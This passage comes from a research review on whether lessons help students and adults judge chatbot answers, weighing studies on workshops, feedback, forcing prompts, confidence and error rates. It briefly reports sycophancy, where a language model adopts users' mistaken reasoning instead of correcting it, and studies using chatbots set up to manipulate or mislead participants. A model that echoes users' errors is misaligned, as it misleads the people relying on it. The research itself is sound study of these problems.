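That is a better result than in Estonia, which suggests that explaining how chatbots work doesn't in itself make people reject good answers. The Estonian students read a similar explanation along with pages of ChatGPT's failures, and the failures seem more likely to have put them off. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in almost every way, including age group, country and subject. A researcher could test it by giving one class the explanation, another the list of failures and a third both.

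Puppart's thesis suggests that learning about chatbots might also reduce over-reliance indirectly, because people who write better prompts get fewer wrong answers. Neither experiment could examine this. The Estonian students looked at screenshots, so they could not benefit from writing better prompts.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, by having people work on a ranking problem while conversing with a language model. In their preliminary results, people whose first attempts were poor received poorer advice, apparently because the model adopted their reasoning instead of correcting it. Teaching people about AI and prompting significantly improved the advice, since the model copied their wrong rankings less directly, but it did not stop errors from spreading through the conversation.

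So a lesson might improve students' final answers even if they judge the chatbot's answers no better than before. The finding also complicates the advice to think first. A student who works out an answer before asking can better judge the reply, but if the student types that answer into the chatbot, it may just repeat it. Writing the answer on paper and leaving it out of the question would be safer.

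## Do lessons with practice work better?

The Estonian students read about ChatGPT's mistakes but did not practise dealing with them. A research team in France gave younger students a longer lesson that included practice. This was the 2026 study in which students' self-ratings did not predict how they handled a chatbot, and it is the closest thing so far to a test of an ordinary school lesson. The team tested 116 students aged 13 to 15 at one school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how language models work and fail, and practised writing prompts and evaluating answers. The other 40 had no training.

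Two days after the workshop, the students worked on six science problems with a chatbot. As in the earlier experiment by Abdelghani and colleagues, each problem came with a suggested prompt. Some prompts were well specified, and others left out information the chatbot needed. Students could use the suggestion or write their own prompt. They then judged the reply, asked follow-up questions if they wanted to, and wrote an answer in their own words.

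| | No training | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up questions after underspecified prompts | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Workshop students rejected many more of the weak prompts but only a few more of the good ones. In Estonia, by contrast, the longer text mostly led students to reject good answers. The workshop students also wrote slightly better final answers, by about 0.3 standard deviations (p = .04). Both groups still averaged little more than half marks, although the best score was 18.3.

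### Judging prompts and judging answers

These results are encouraging, but they don't quite show calibrated reliance. If a well-specified prompt counts as a right answer and an underspecified one as a wrong answer, the percentages in the table give a sensitivity (d') of 0.62 for the workshop group and 0.38 for the others. The researchers instead calculated d' for each student and found averages of 0.53 and 0.28. That difference could be due to chance (p = .15), and its rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.59. The workshop may therefore have greatly improved students' ability to tell good prompts from bad, or not improved it at all.

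The researchers found no difference in response bias either, but they measured it with β, which depends on both sensitivity (d') and caution (the criterion, c), since ln β = c × d'. The percentages in the table give a β of about 0.8 for both groups, but c is −0.35 for the workshop students and −0.62 for the other group. So the workshop students had probably become somewhat warier of all the prompts, even if they had also become better at judging them.

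Accepting a prompt is also different from accepting an answer. A student who rejects a vague prompt has useful knowledge of what to tell a chatbot, but may still believe a false reply to a perfect prompt. The students' judgements of the replies are closer to calibrated reliance, and workshop students made these more accurately. However, the analysis compared these judgements by type of prompt, and the quality of a prompt doesn't reliably predict the quality of the reply. In the earlier experiment, pupils got some useful replies to vague suggested prompts and some poor replies to good ones. A student who had learned to distrust any reply to a vague prompt could therefore do well on this measure without reading the replies closely.

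How much of the difference the workshop caused is also uncertain. Class timetables, rather than random assignment, determined who attended, so the two groups may have differed in science ability. Another 27 students, about a quarter of all who attended the workshop, missed the test. If they were weaker or less interested than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was.

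### Acting on a doubt

The researchers think the workshop mainly taught students to act on doubts they already had. On this view, an untrained student may notice that a prompt is vague, use it anyway and accept whatever answer comes back. The pupils Abdelghani and colleagues studied also often used suggestions they had judged poor.

Students' behaviour after their first decision gives this reading some support. Among workshop students who accepted an underspecified prompt, those who asked follow-up questions wrote better final answers, by about five points out of 20. Untrained students who asked saw no such benefit. When untrained students rejected a well-specified prompt, their final answers scored 4.3 points lower than when they accepted one, presumably because their own versions left out something important. Workshop students' answers scored 1.6 points higher after rejecting a well-specified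 prompt than after accepting one. A mistaken rejection does little harm if the student can write an equally good prompt, and neither d' nor c measures that ability.

But the students chose whether to ask follow-up questions, so those who asked may have been better at science. The researchers also point out that students' sensitivity to weak prompts predicted their final scores in the workshop group but not reliably in the untrained group. That difference between the groups was not itself significant (p = .07), and with only 40 untrained students, the study could easily have missed a real link. The uncertain result for d' also doesn't mean that students noticed no more than before. The study doesn't establish the explanation, but it is plausible, and a teacher could easily act on it by spending less of a lesson on why chatbots fail and more on what to do about a suspicious reply.

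### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), American adults practised by acting out a language model's training. For about 15 minutes, they chose the most likely next fragment of a text, imitated sample answers to questions and picked the better of two acceptable replies. A display showed their errors or rewards changing as they went. They also saw examples of stereotyped and manipulative text, and of how a model can use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

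Each of the 274 participants then chatted with one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, and the second tried to get money from them without naming a cause. The third helped them book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "featured".

| Chatbot's aim | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
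| Money for no stated cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Booking a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Overall, the role-play reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent after adjusting for people's background (p = .045). The evidence is fairly weak, because a simple comparison of the two totals gives a p value of about .06.

More importantly for calibrated reliance, the charity lost about as much support as the scam. If donating counts as accepting a good request and paying the scammer as accepting a bad one, sensitivity is 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the role-play, while the criterion moves from −0.12 to 0.07. After the role-play, people turned down more requests of both kinds and were no better at telling them apart. The comparison is rough, because there is nothing wrong with declining to give to charity.

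Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the role-play seems to build general resistance, but they see signs of discernment too. Among people who paid, those who had done the role-play gave more to the charity on average ($72 against $63) and less to the scammer ($43 against $61). They also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful. However, only 11 people in each group paid the scammer, and participants knew they would not lose real money.

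The role-play's participants may have become resistant because they saw examples of manipulation just before a chatbot tried to persuade them, rather than because they acted anything out. Reading the same examples might have worked as well. A control group that only read them would have shown whether the role-play added anything.

### Hunting for the chatbot's mistakes

Other lessons have children look for errors themselves. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, ran two workshops for 26 middle-school girls in total in the United States. In a guessing game, the girls saw screenshots of five ChatGPT answers and decided whether each was correct. Three were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of research papers and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls judged these three answers correct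 59 per cent of the time, although the researchers had already shown them that ChatGPT can be biased.

The girls' reasons for trusting ChatGPT's answers had little to do with whether the answers were true. Some trusted the Google Docs instructions because the steps were numbered, or the list of papers because it gave dates. The visible working in the multiplication convinced some girls that ChatGPT had done it properly, but it led others to find the mistake. In one workshop, a few girls thought the working looked odd and did the multiplication by hand, and others then did the same. Only 36 per cent of that workshop accepted the answer, compared with 67 per cent of the other, where very few tried the multiplication themselves. Girls in both workshops could presumably multiply, so the difference may have come mostly from whether anyone thought to check. That suggests a habit of checking can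 spread through a class, though two small groups can differ for many reasons.

Once they knew the answers, the girls became much more critical. If ChatGPT could not even multiply, one asked, "why should we trust it with medical questions?" Her caution about medical advice is sensible, but a failed multiplication is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT answers medical questions. Solyst and colleagues describe the change as disillusionment and consider the girls' new view of ChatGPT more realistic. The girls did not judge a second set of answers, so it is unclear whether they became better at finding errors or only less trusting.

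Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, made the errors much easier to see. Over two 90-minute sessions at a summer camp, 21 children aged 6 to 11 solved visual puzzles by working out a rule from examples and colouring in a grid. They then asked GPT-4o to solve the same puzzles. One group agreed that it would solve an easy one, and a girl explained that "AI kind of knows everything". The group burst out laughing when it got the puzzle wrong.

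The children could also ask the model to explain its solution, and some noticed that the explanation didn't match the grid. One explanation described a teal frame with white corners, and an 11-year-old pointed out that a teal frame would need teal corners. Adults noticed this kind of contradiction more readily after a video about how language models work. Without being told to, a seven-year-old asked for the same solution several times and saw that "it changes every time", which led his partner to conclude that the AI was just guessing.

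The puzzles worked well because the children had already solved them and knew what the right answer looked like, which usually won't be true of their homework. GPT-4o was wrong most of the time in the sessions the researchers describe, so a child who rejected every solution would have done well. One boy decided that "AI is stupid". The study had no comparison group and no later test with written answers. Newer models solve many puzzles of this kind, so a teacher would have to keep finding harder ones or use an old model.

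*The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (Hosseini, 2026) describes a university database course built around errors in AI output. Each week, students criticised and corrected faulty output, such as a diagram that broke the rules of database design. The thirteen students' average score on a seven-question test of database knowledge rose from 4.25 to 6.83. However, students should know more about databases after any database course, and these students had seen the questions before. There was no comparison group, and Hosseini did not measure reliance. Still, correcting AI output has an advantage over a separate lesson about chatbots, because students learn the subject they need to know to spot the errors.

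### What feedback teaches

In all of these lessons, students received feedback on which answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this feedback on its own. In the paper's third experiment, American undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and facts. Some of them then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the model was either always right or always wrong. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each discussion.

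The fifth discussion covered the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it talked out of their correct answer.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students given feedback soon learned to resist a model that misled them, but those without feedback did not become significantly less likely to follow it, even after it had misled them four times. This agrees with the automation experiments, in which people checked an aid more carefully after experiencing its failures.

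But feedback also made students more likely to give up a correct answer when a model that had been reliable until then contradicted it. Averaged over this model and the one that was always wrong, 44 per cent of students gave up their correct answer with feedback and 43 per cent without it. The students had learned how far to trust the model they were using in general, which is calibration in Lee and See's sense, but not how to recognise a wrong answer from a model that is usually right. A chatbot that helps with homework is more like the usually reliable model than the one that was always wrong.

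The first two experiments suggest the same conclusion. In both, the last question was one the students felt unsure about, and the model argued for the truth with some students and for a falsehood with others. In the first experiment, with feedback, it persuaded 76 per cent of students when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong, a difference well within chance. In the second, without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times still persuaded 89 per cent. All these students had read that the model might be wrong and that they should think critically about its advice.

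Students might learn more from a model with a mixed record. In the first experiment, some students had a model that was right twice and wrong twice, so they could not use its record to decide what to do next. Compared with students whose model had always been wrong, they moved further towards its last answer when it was true than when it was false. Jones and colleagues advise caution about this result because students overall moved no further towards true answers than false ones. However, it fits Leder and colleagues' finding that exercises with feedback improved players' judgement of news.

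The feedback in these experiments gave only the correct answer. A teacher can also explain what was wrong with the chatbot's reasoning and how a student might have noticed, which is more likely to help the student judge the chatbot's next answer. None of the experiments tested this kind of feedback.

### Prompts that make people stop

Designers can build a pause into the tool instead of teaching people to think before accepting an answer. Such devices, called cognitive forcing functions, come from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice by making people answer first or wait. Participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

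Later research has tried to find out which interruptions help enough to justify the annoyance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, and a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

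The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more demanding. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the less effective kind. The main results concern over-reliance, so they don't show whether people also rejected more of the good drafts.

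Forcing people to stop can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in making decisions, cites research in which this made automation bias worse. It also mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings, and lists devices that make people read or highlight something first.

A question built into a chatbot appears just when someone is about to accept an answer, whereas a student may have forgotten last month's lesson by then. But it helps only in tools that include it, and most students will use an ordinary chatbot at home. A teacher could get some of both benefits by having students practise asking what an answer takes for granted until they do it unprompted. The French workshop students asked extra follow-up questions, which suggests that teenagers can pick up such a habit, at least for two days.

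### Practice, feedback, time or knowledge?

Feedback is the only one of these ingredients whose effect an experiment has isolated. Jones and colleagues gave feedback to only some students and kept the rest of the task the same. The students who received it had a better sense of whether a particular model deserved trust, and the feedback must have caused that difference.

No study has isolated the effect of practice in the same way. The French workshop combined practice with explanations of how language models work, and the comparison group got neither, so a two-hour lecture or the practice alone might have worked as well. The role-play experiment has the same problem, since its control group learned about a different subject.

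The effect of time is just as hard to separate from the effect of practice. The workshop lasted about thirty times as long as the Estonian students spent reading, and the extra time alone could explain its better results. But the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong, while the role-play changed people's decisions in 15 minutes. The studies differ so much in their participants and tasks that comparing the length of their training is of very little use.

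There is better evidence that subject knowledge matters, although it doesn't come from randomised comparisons. At the start of their first two experiments, before students had any evidence of how reliable the model was, Jones and colleagues had it challenge answers that students were very sure of. Students gave up 84 per cent of their wrong answers and only 57 per cent of their right ones. On questions they felt unsure about, they were no more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. Students who are right about something they know well probably have reasons to set against the model's argument, while students who are guessing have none. The contrast could also be partly due to differences between the questions.

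To find out which parts of a lesson help, a school could teach four similar groups differently and ask them all to judge the same set of right and wrong chatbot answers about a topic such as photosynthesis. One group would hear a talk about how chatbots fail, and another would spend the same time practising on sample answers. A third would practise and be told after each answer whether they had judged it correctly, and the fourth would have an extra lesson on photosynthesis and hear nothing about chatbots. If the fourth group did best, the school would have a good reason to teach students about chatbots in biology and history lessons, where they can check the answers against something they have just learned.

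## Does instruction raise confidence more than judgement?

A lesson that makes students better at judging chatbots should also make them more confident. But if their confidence rises and their judgement doesn't improve, they may stop looking for errors because they feel sure they can spot them. "Confidence" can mean three things here: what students think of their own AI skills, how far they trust the chatbot, and how sure they are that a particular answer is right.

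Trust in AI and confidence in one's own abilities can have opposite effects on behaviour. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes a survey of 319 people who used generative AI for office work and similar jobs. People with more trust in the AI put less effort into thinking critically, while those with more confidence in their own abilities evaluated its output more actively. But in the *Knowing About Knowing* experiment, people who overrated themselves tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Koch also describes an experiment with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people surer of an AI's answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

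### Thirty minutes of training for doctors

A half-hour workshop at the Mayo Clinic in the United States changed one kind of confidence but left another almost unchanged. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Stephenson, Daum and colleagues (2026) report teaching it to hospital residents, who are doctors still in training. The residents asked a chatbot of their choice about a fictional patient and found that its replies often differed from those their colleagues got. They then learned to check a reply in three steps: rephrasing the question and probing the chatbot's uncertainty, comparing its claims with trusted sources, and considering whether the advice suits the patient. Between July and December 2025, 53 residents completed a survey just before the workshop and 44 completed one just after.

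| Residents who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Felt confident appraising AI output | 60.4% | 79.5% |
| Worried about inaccurate predictions | 69.8% | 88.6% |
| Worried about bias | 77.4% | 88.6% |
| Trusted AI-based clinical tools | 60.4% | 65.9% |

The residents' confidence in their own skill rose much more than their trust in AI, and they also worried more about its errors. This is a sensible combination, and the researchers wanted it, but nobody tested whether the residents could recognise a wrong recommendation.

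Even the rise in confidence is uncertain. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not compare each resident's two answers, and fewer residents completed the second survey. If the 44 who did were all among the original 53, and the nine who dropped out all lacked confidence, only 66 per cent of the original group would have felt confident after the workshop, barely more than before it.

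### Feeling more literate without a lesson

A comparison group can show how much of such a rise comes from the teaching. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 605 American adults to an interactive tutorial about AI, the same material as a plain document, or no tutorial. The interactive version let people change settings and see how the AI's output changed. Each person dealt with one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, or how the choices behind a dataset shape what an AI learns from it.

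Before and after instruction, participants rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 18 statements such as "I know definitions of artificial intelligence". In multiple-choice questions, they also chose the main problem and the best remedy in realistic cases, such as a company that uses AI to sift job applications.

Self-ratings rose significantly on all four topics among people who used the interactive tutorial. Their average rise across the topics was 0.15 points, compared with 0.10 for people who read the document. But people who received neither also rated themselves 0.07 points higher the second time, perhaps because the questions had made them think about AI. After adjusting for first ratings, the researchers found no significant difference between the three groups.

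People who used the interactive tutorial on diversity improved their test scores from 69 to 81 per cent, while those with no tutorial improved from 63 to 71 per cent. Across all topics, the groups' final scores did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for first scores. The interactive tutorial's clearest advantage over no tutorial was on questions about the topics people had not studied.

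People who took the interactive tutorial on language models rated themselves 0.21 points higher afterwards, the largest rise of any group, yet some of their test scores fell. Some scores also fell among people who had read the document or had no tutorial, and the second test used different questions, which may have been harder. The results show that people can feel more literate without doing better on a test, but not that the tutorial made anyone worse.

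### Solving more problems, with the same overestimate

A study of adults who had no lesson gives another reason to worry about confidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logical reasoning problems from the law school admission test, with ChatGPT on the same screen. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

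On average, participants solved 13.0 problems and thought they had solved 16.5. Even the best scorers, who solved 16, estimated their score at 17.7 on average. When the researchers asked how participants had used ChatGPT, 59 per cent gave answers that suggested heavy reliance, such as pasting in the questions and accepting the replies. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the version later published in a journal, reports that most people rarely sent more than one message per question.

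The second study suggests that ChatGPT was not to blame for the overestimate. It compared 245 people who used ChatGPT with 207 who did not, and promised both groups extra money for accurate estimates.

| | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers, out of 100 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
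| Confidence in wrong answers, out of 100 | 82.6 | 73.0 |

People with ChatGPT solved more problems than people without it and knew they had done better, but both groups overestimated their scores by about the same amount. Koch's summary, that AI widens the gap between people's estimates and their scores, fits only the first study, which took its comparison group from earlier research. But ChatGPT users were more confident in their answers, whether right or wrong, so a student's feeling of certainty would be little help in deciding which answers to check.

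### Why the link with AI literacy is hard to interpret

Fernandes and colleagues also report that participants with higher AI literacy assessed themselves less accurately. At the end of the session, participants who had used ChatGPT rated themselves on 31 statements about their technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, but did not solve significantly more problems.

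These correlations are small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the differences between people. The other two parts of the questionnaire had even weaker links with overestimation. Critical appraisal had a significant link only in the second study (r = 0.14), and practical use had no significant link in either study.

The finding does not show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, because the study involved no teaching. The questionnaire also recorded only what participants thought they knew, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. People who rate their own abilities generously will probably claim both more AI knowledge and more correct answers, so the two could be correlated even if knowledge of AI had no effect on confidence.

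Participants rated their AI literacy after working on the problems, so those who believed they had done well with ChatGPT may have concluded that they understood AI. The researchers did not give the questionnaire to the people who worked without ChatGPT. It is therefore unclear whether people who claim to know a lot about AI also overestimate themselves when they work without it.

### A little knowledge of AI

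The relation between AI knowledge and reliance may not be linear. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries decide within seconds whether a partly or completely obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After answering, participants usually saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

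Researchers expected people with no background in AI to distrust it and those with a little to trust it too much, because beginners may feel that they understand a subject before they know its limits. The results roughly matched. According to their statistical model, people with the least background switched after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with more background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

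The fall at the top is smaller than the 16 per cent figure suggests. That figure matches the model's prediction for a perfect background score of 1, but the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86. The published formula gives about 19 per cent for that score, almost the same as for people with no background.

The score is also a weak measure of what people knew. Four-fifths of it came from familiarity with AI and experience of using it, and the rest came from a two-question quiz. The quiz was so hard that only 25 people got full marks.

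More switching also doesn't necessarily mean more over-reliance, because the advice could be right. The curve is closer to a measure of the criterion (c), or how readily people switch, than of sensitivity (d'), or how well they tell right advice from wrong.

One result suggests that AI background helped people choose better. Among participants who did badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. But people with more background may differ in many other ways, including how well they recognise aircraft.

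Horowitz and Kahn compared different people rather than the same people before and after a lesson, so this curve may not show the effect of teaching. If teaching did move pupils along the curve, a first course on AI might make them more willing to take AI's advice, because most would go from no background to a little.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy had better-calibrated views of AI than the general public and showed less automation bias. It suggests that training in decision-making and AI can reduce this bias. However, the academy selects its students, so they may have been better judges before the training.

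### Do students overrate their own AI literacy?

To find out whether students overrate their AI literacy, researchers need to compare what the students claim with what they can do. The study of Chinese teenagers' trust in chatbots concludes that they generally overrate their AI literacy, but it offers little evidence. The researchers surveyed 152 students in Shanghai with an average age of 16, then interviewed 15 of them. Most interviewees said they understood AI fairly well, but when asked how it worked, they could only say what it did, such as chatting or answering questions.

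This suggests that some teenagers mistake familiarity for understanding, but the researchers gave no knowledge test, and the 15 volunteers may not resemble the other students. The literacy questionnaire also covered much more than how AI works. For example, a student who uses a chatbot for homework every evening can agree with the statement "Artificial intelligence is closely related to my daily life" without overestimating anything.

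The interviews in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* also suggest that seeing errors may not correct misplaced trust. Many students blamed a wrong answer on how they had asked the question and tried rewording it. Sometimes they would have been right, because vague questions tend to get worse replies. But a student who always takes the blame will lose confidence in their own prompting rather than in the chatbot, however many mistakes it makes. In the survey, students' self-rated AI literacy did not correlate significantly with their trust in chatbots (r = 0.10).

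In Hosseini's study of the database course built around AI errors, students began by rating their own AI literacy and answering five questions on subjects such as prompts and the fragments of text that language models process. Those who rated themselves more highly tended to score lower (r = −0.39), which Hosseini suggests could mean that students overestimate their abilities.

With only about a dozen students, the true correlation could plausibly be from roughly −0.8 to 0.2. A correlation also can't show whether people overestimate themselves. If every student in a class expected two more marks than they got, their expectations would correlate perfectly with their scores even though all of them were overconfident. The students also rated themselves before the course, so the result doesn't show how the teaching affected their confidence.

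### When confidence does not rise

The French workshop changed what students did but barely changed how they rated themselves, which suggests that instruction doesn't mainly make students more confident. In Estonia, the longer text made students feel better informed about how ChatGPT works, but no more confident in their answers.

People don't always overestimate themselves when they work with AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. One group had worked without AI, one had used an AI assistant, and three had used an assistant with added feedback on their thinking, rewards for effort, or both. On average, each group scored 0.5 to 0.9 questions higher than it had predicted, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves may depend on the task and on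 when they make the estimate.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that AI lessons raise confidence more than judgement. The Mayo Clinic workshop may have had that effect, but nobody measured the residents' judgement. Self-ratings are still a poor way to evaluate a lesson, because they can rise without any teaching and stay the same when behaviour changes.

### Measuring both in the same students

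To settle this question, researchers would randomly assign students to a lesson about chatbots or an equally long lesson on something else, then measure every student's self-rating and accuracy. Zhao and colleagues came close, but their participants rated themselves from 1 to 5 and took a test marked as a percentage, so subtracting one score from the other can't show who was overconfident.

A better approach would be to ask students to predict how many of 20 chatbot answers, some right and some wrong, they will judge correctly. Students would then judge the answers, and researchers could compare each prediction with the score. Students could also rate their trust in the chatbot and their certainty about each decision, which would show whether the lesson made them surer of everything or only of the decisions they got right. To reliably detect a modest difference of 0.3 standard deviations,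 researchers would need about 175 students in each group, and more if they assigned whole classes rather than individual students.

Suppose students who had the other lesson expected to judge 14 answers correctly and managed 12, while those who had the chatbot lesson expected 17 and managed 13. The chatbot lesson would have improved their judgement by one answer and doubled their overestimate from two answers to four. A school that measured only accuracy or only confidence would see a gain, small in accuracy and large in confidence, but would miss that the chatbot lesson had left students with a less accurate idea of how often they would be fooled.

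## Do lessons in caution still help when chatbots are usually right?

Studies of how people handle a chatbot's mistakes usually include many mistakes. Puppart and Aru chose puzzles so that half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, and Pitts and colleagues planted errors in six of their 14 suggestions. They had a practical reason, since a student would have to judge about 80 answers to see four wrong ones from a chatbot that errs 5 per cent of the time. Puppart and Aru's Estonian students saw four in eight answers. But the chatbots students use at home may be right far more often than those in the studies, and a lesson that makes students reject more answers could then lead them to reject many good ones for each error they catch.

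### Error rates in 2026

Even in autumn 2023, ChatGPT made errors in only 17.8 per cent of the conversations that Zheng and colleagues studied. Results on the Kangaroo contest, which supplied the Estonian puzzles, give a rough idea of the progress since. *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, the model whose answers the Estonian students saw, got 43.7 per cent of about 1,700 Kangaroo problems right in English. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 94.9 per cent right on 168 problems from the 2025 contest. The problem sets differ, but not enough to explain the 51-point gap.

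GPT-5.5 also scored about 97 per cent on two 2026 American contests for strong high-school mathematicians. OpenAI has released better models since, and Dekoninck and colleagues now test models on research mathematics instead of school contests.

A chatbot's score also depends on its settings. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, gave 24 models South Korea's university entrance exam within hours of its release in November 2025. GPT-5 models got full marks under some conditions, but GPT-5's score fell to 82.6 out of 100 when it was set to do the least reasoning before answering. A student who chooses a chatbot's fastest setting may therefore see more errors than the best scores suggest.

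An error rate of 5 per cent is a reasonable estimate for a strong model on school mathematics in English, and ordinary homework is easier than contest problems. Much of the homework in history or biology consists of factual questions that a chatbot answers with sources, and there seems to be no comparable 2026 figure for such questions.

### Where the errors are now

The remaining mistakes in mathematics often involve pictures. Contestants in the 2024 Kangaroo did better on problems with figures than on problems in words alone, while the models did worse. As a result, one 2025 model, Kimi-Thinking-2506, did better than about 95 per cent of contestants at several of the middle levels but only about 47 per cent at the lowest level, where many problems mainly require looking carefully at a drawing. A student who checks only the answers to hard questions, expecting the chatbot to get easy ones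 right, would miss mistakes like these.

Accuracy also depends on language, though less for the best models. Kimi's accuracy fell from 50.5 per cent in English to 24.8 per cent in languages with little presence online, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 76.4 to 75.4 per cent. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a test of Bangla maths problems for grades 6 to 8, GPT-4 scored below 70 per cent in every grade.

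Students can also introduce errors, because Koyuturk and colleagues found that a model may adopt mistakes that users type in. A struggling student who types in a wrong first attempt may therefore face a higher error rate than a classmate using the same chatbot. Benchmarks don't measure this difference because they use questions without such mistakes.

### Counting good decisions

A short formula shows how much the error rate matters. Let *p* be the share of a chatbot's answers that are right (it has nothing to do with a p value). A student makes a good decision by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Students accept a share H of the right answers, which contributes *p*H to the total. They accept a share F of the wrong answers and so reject 1 − F of them, which contributes (1 − *p*)(1 − F). Therefore:

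share of good decisions = *p*H + (1 − *p*)(1 − F)

In Estonia, students who read the control text had an H of 0.809 and an F of 0.559. Those who read the longer text about how ChatGPT works and its limits had an H of 0.632 and an F of 0.487. The table applies these figures to chatbots of different quality and adds a student who accepts everything.

| Share of answers that are right | Control text | Longer text | Accepting everything |
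|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 57.2% | 50% |
| 80% | 73.5% | 60.8% | 80% |
| 95% | 79.0% | 62.6% | 95% |

The gap between the two groups grows from 5 to 16 points as the chatbot improves. With only 36 students, the size of the gap is very uncertain, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the bottom row runs from 2 to 31 points. On these figures, the longer text would lead to more good decisions only if the chatbot were wrong more than 71 per cent of the time.

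When chatbots are usually right, a lesson that teaches judgement works better than one that relies on warnings. The two hypothetical lessons each cut over-reliance from 60 to 40 per cent, one through warnings and the other through practice, and both helped when half the answers were wrong. When 95 per cent of answers are right, the warnings reduce good decisions from 87.5 to 77.1 per cent, while the practice raises them to 88.5 per cent. The practice gains only one percentage point because there are so few errors to catch.

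### Why accepting everything isn't the answer

The formula counts every mistake equally, so the bottom row of the table seems to favour blind trust. Out of 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time, the longer text would stop students from accepting about four wrong answers and make them reject about 168 more right ones. It would be worth using only if accepting a wrong answer did about 47 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true for the dose of a medicine, but it's hard to believe for a geometry exercise.

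Rejecting a right answer may also do no harm, because the student may still solve the problem. Puppart and Aru prevented this by removing ChatGPT's answer from the options. If students could solve half of the problems where they had rejected a right answer and, as in Estonia, about a third of those where they had rejected a wrong one, the gap in final correct answers would be about eight points instead of 16. The extra caution would still take them more time, though they might learn some mathematics.

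The calculation also assumes that H and F stay the same as chatbots improve, and they probably don't. Students who find that a chatbot is nearly always right may accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. F could also rise even among students who still look for errors, if newer models mostly make subtler mistakes. GPT-4o's answer that an object weighed −200 grams gave students a chance to notice something wrong.

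### When errors are rare, people stop looking

Laboratory work on rare targets suggests that people taught to check chatbots' answers may not keep looking for errors when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people monitoring for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling images also missed more targets when targets were rare. In one version, where a tenth of the images contained a target, they missed more than half the targets. They also raised fewer false alarms, so they seem to have become more reluctant to report a target (a change in criterion).

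Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced mistakes in that experiment, but it did not reduce misses in this condition. When most people miss a target, they outvote the few who saw it. A class that votes on whether a chatbot's answer is right could miss errors for the same reason.

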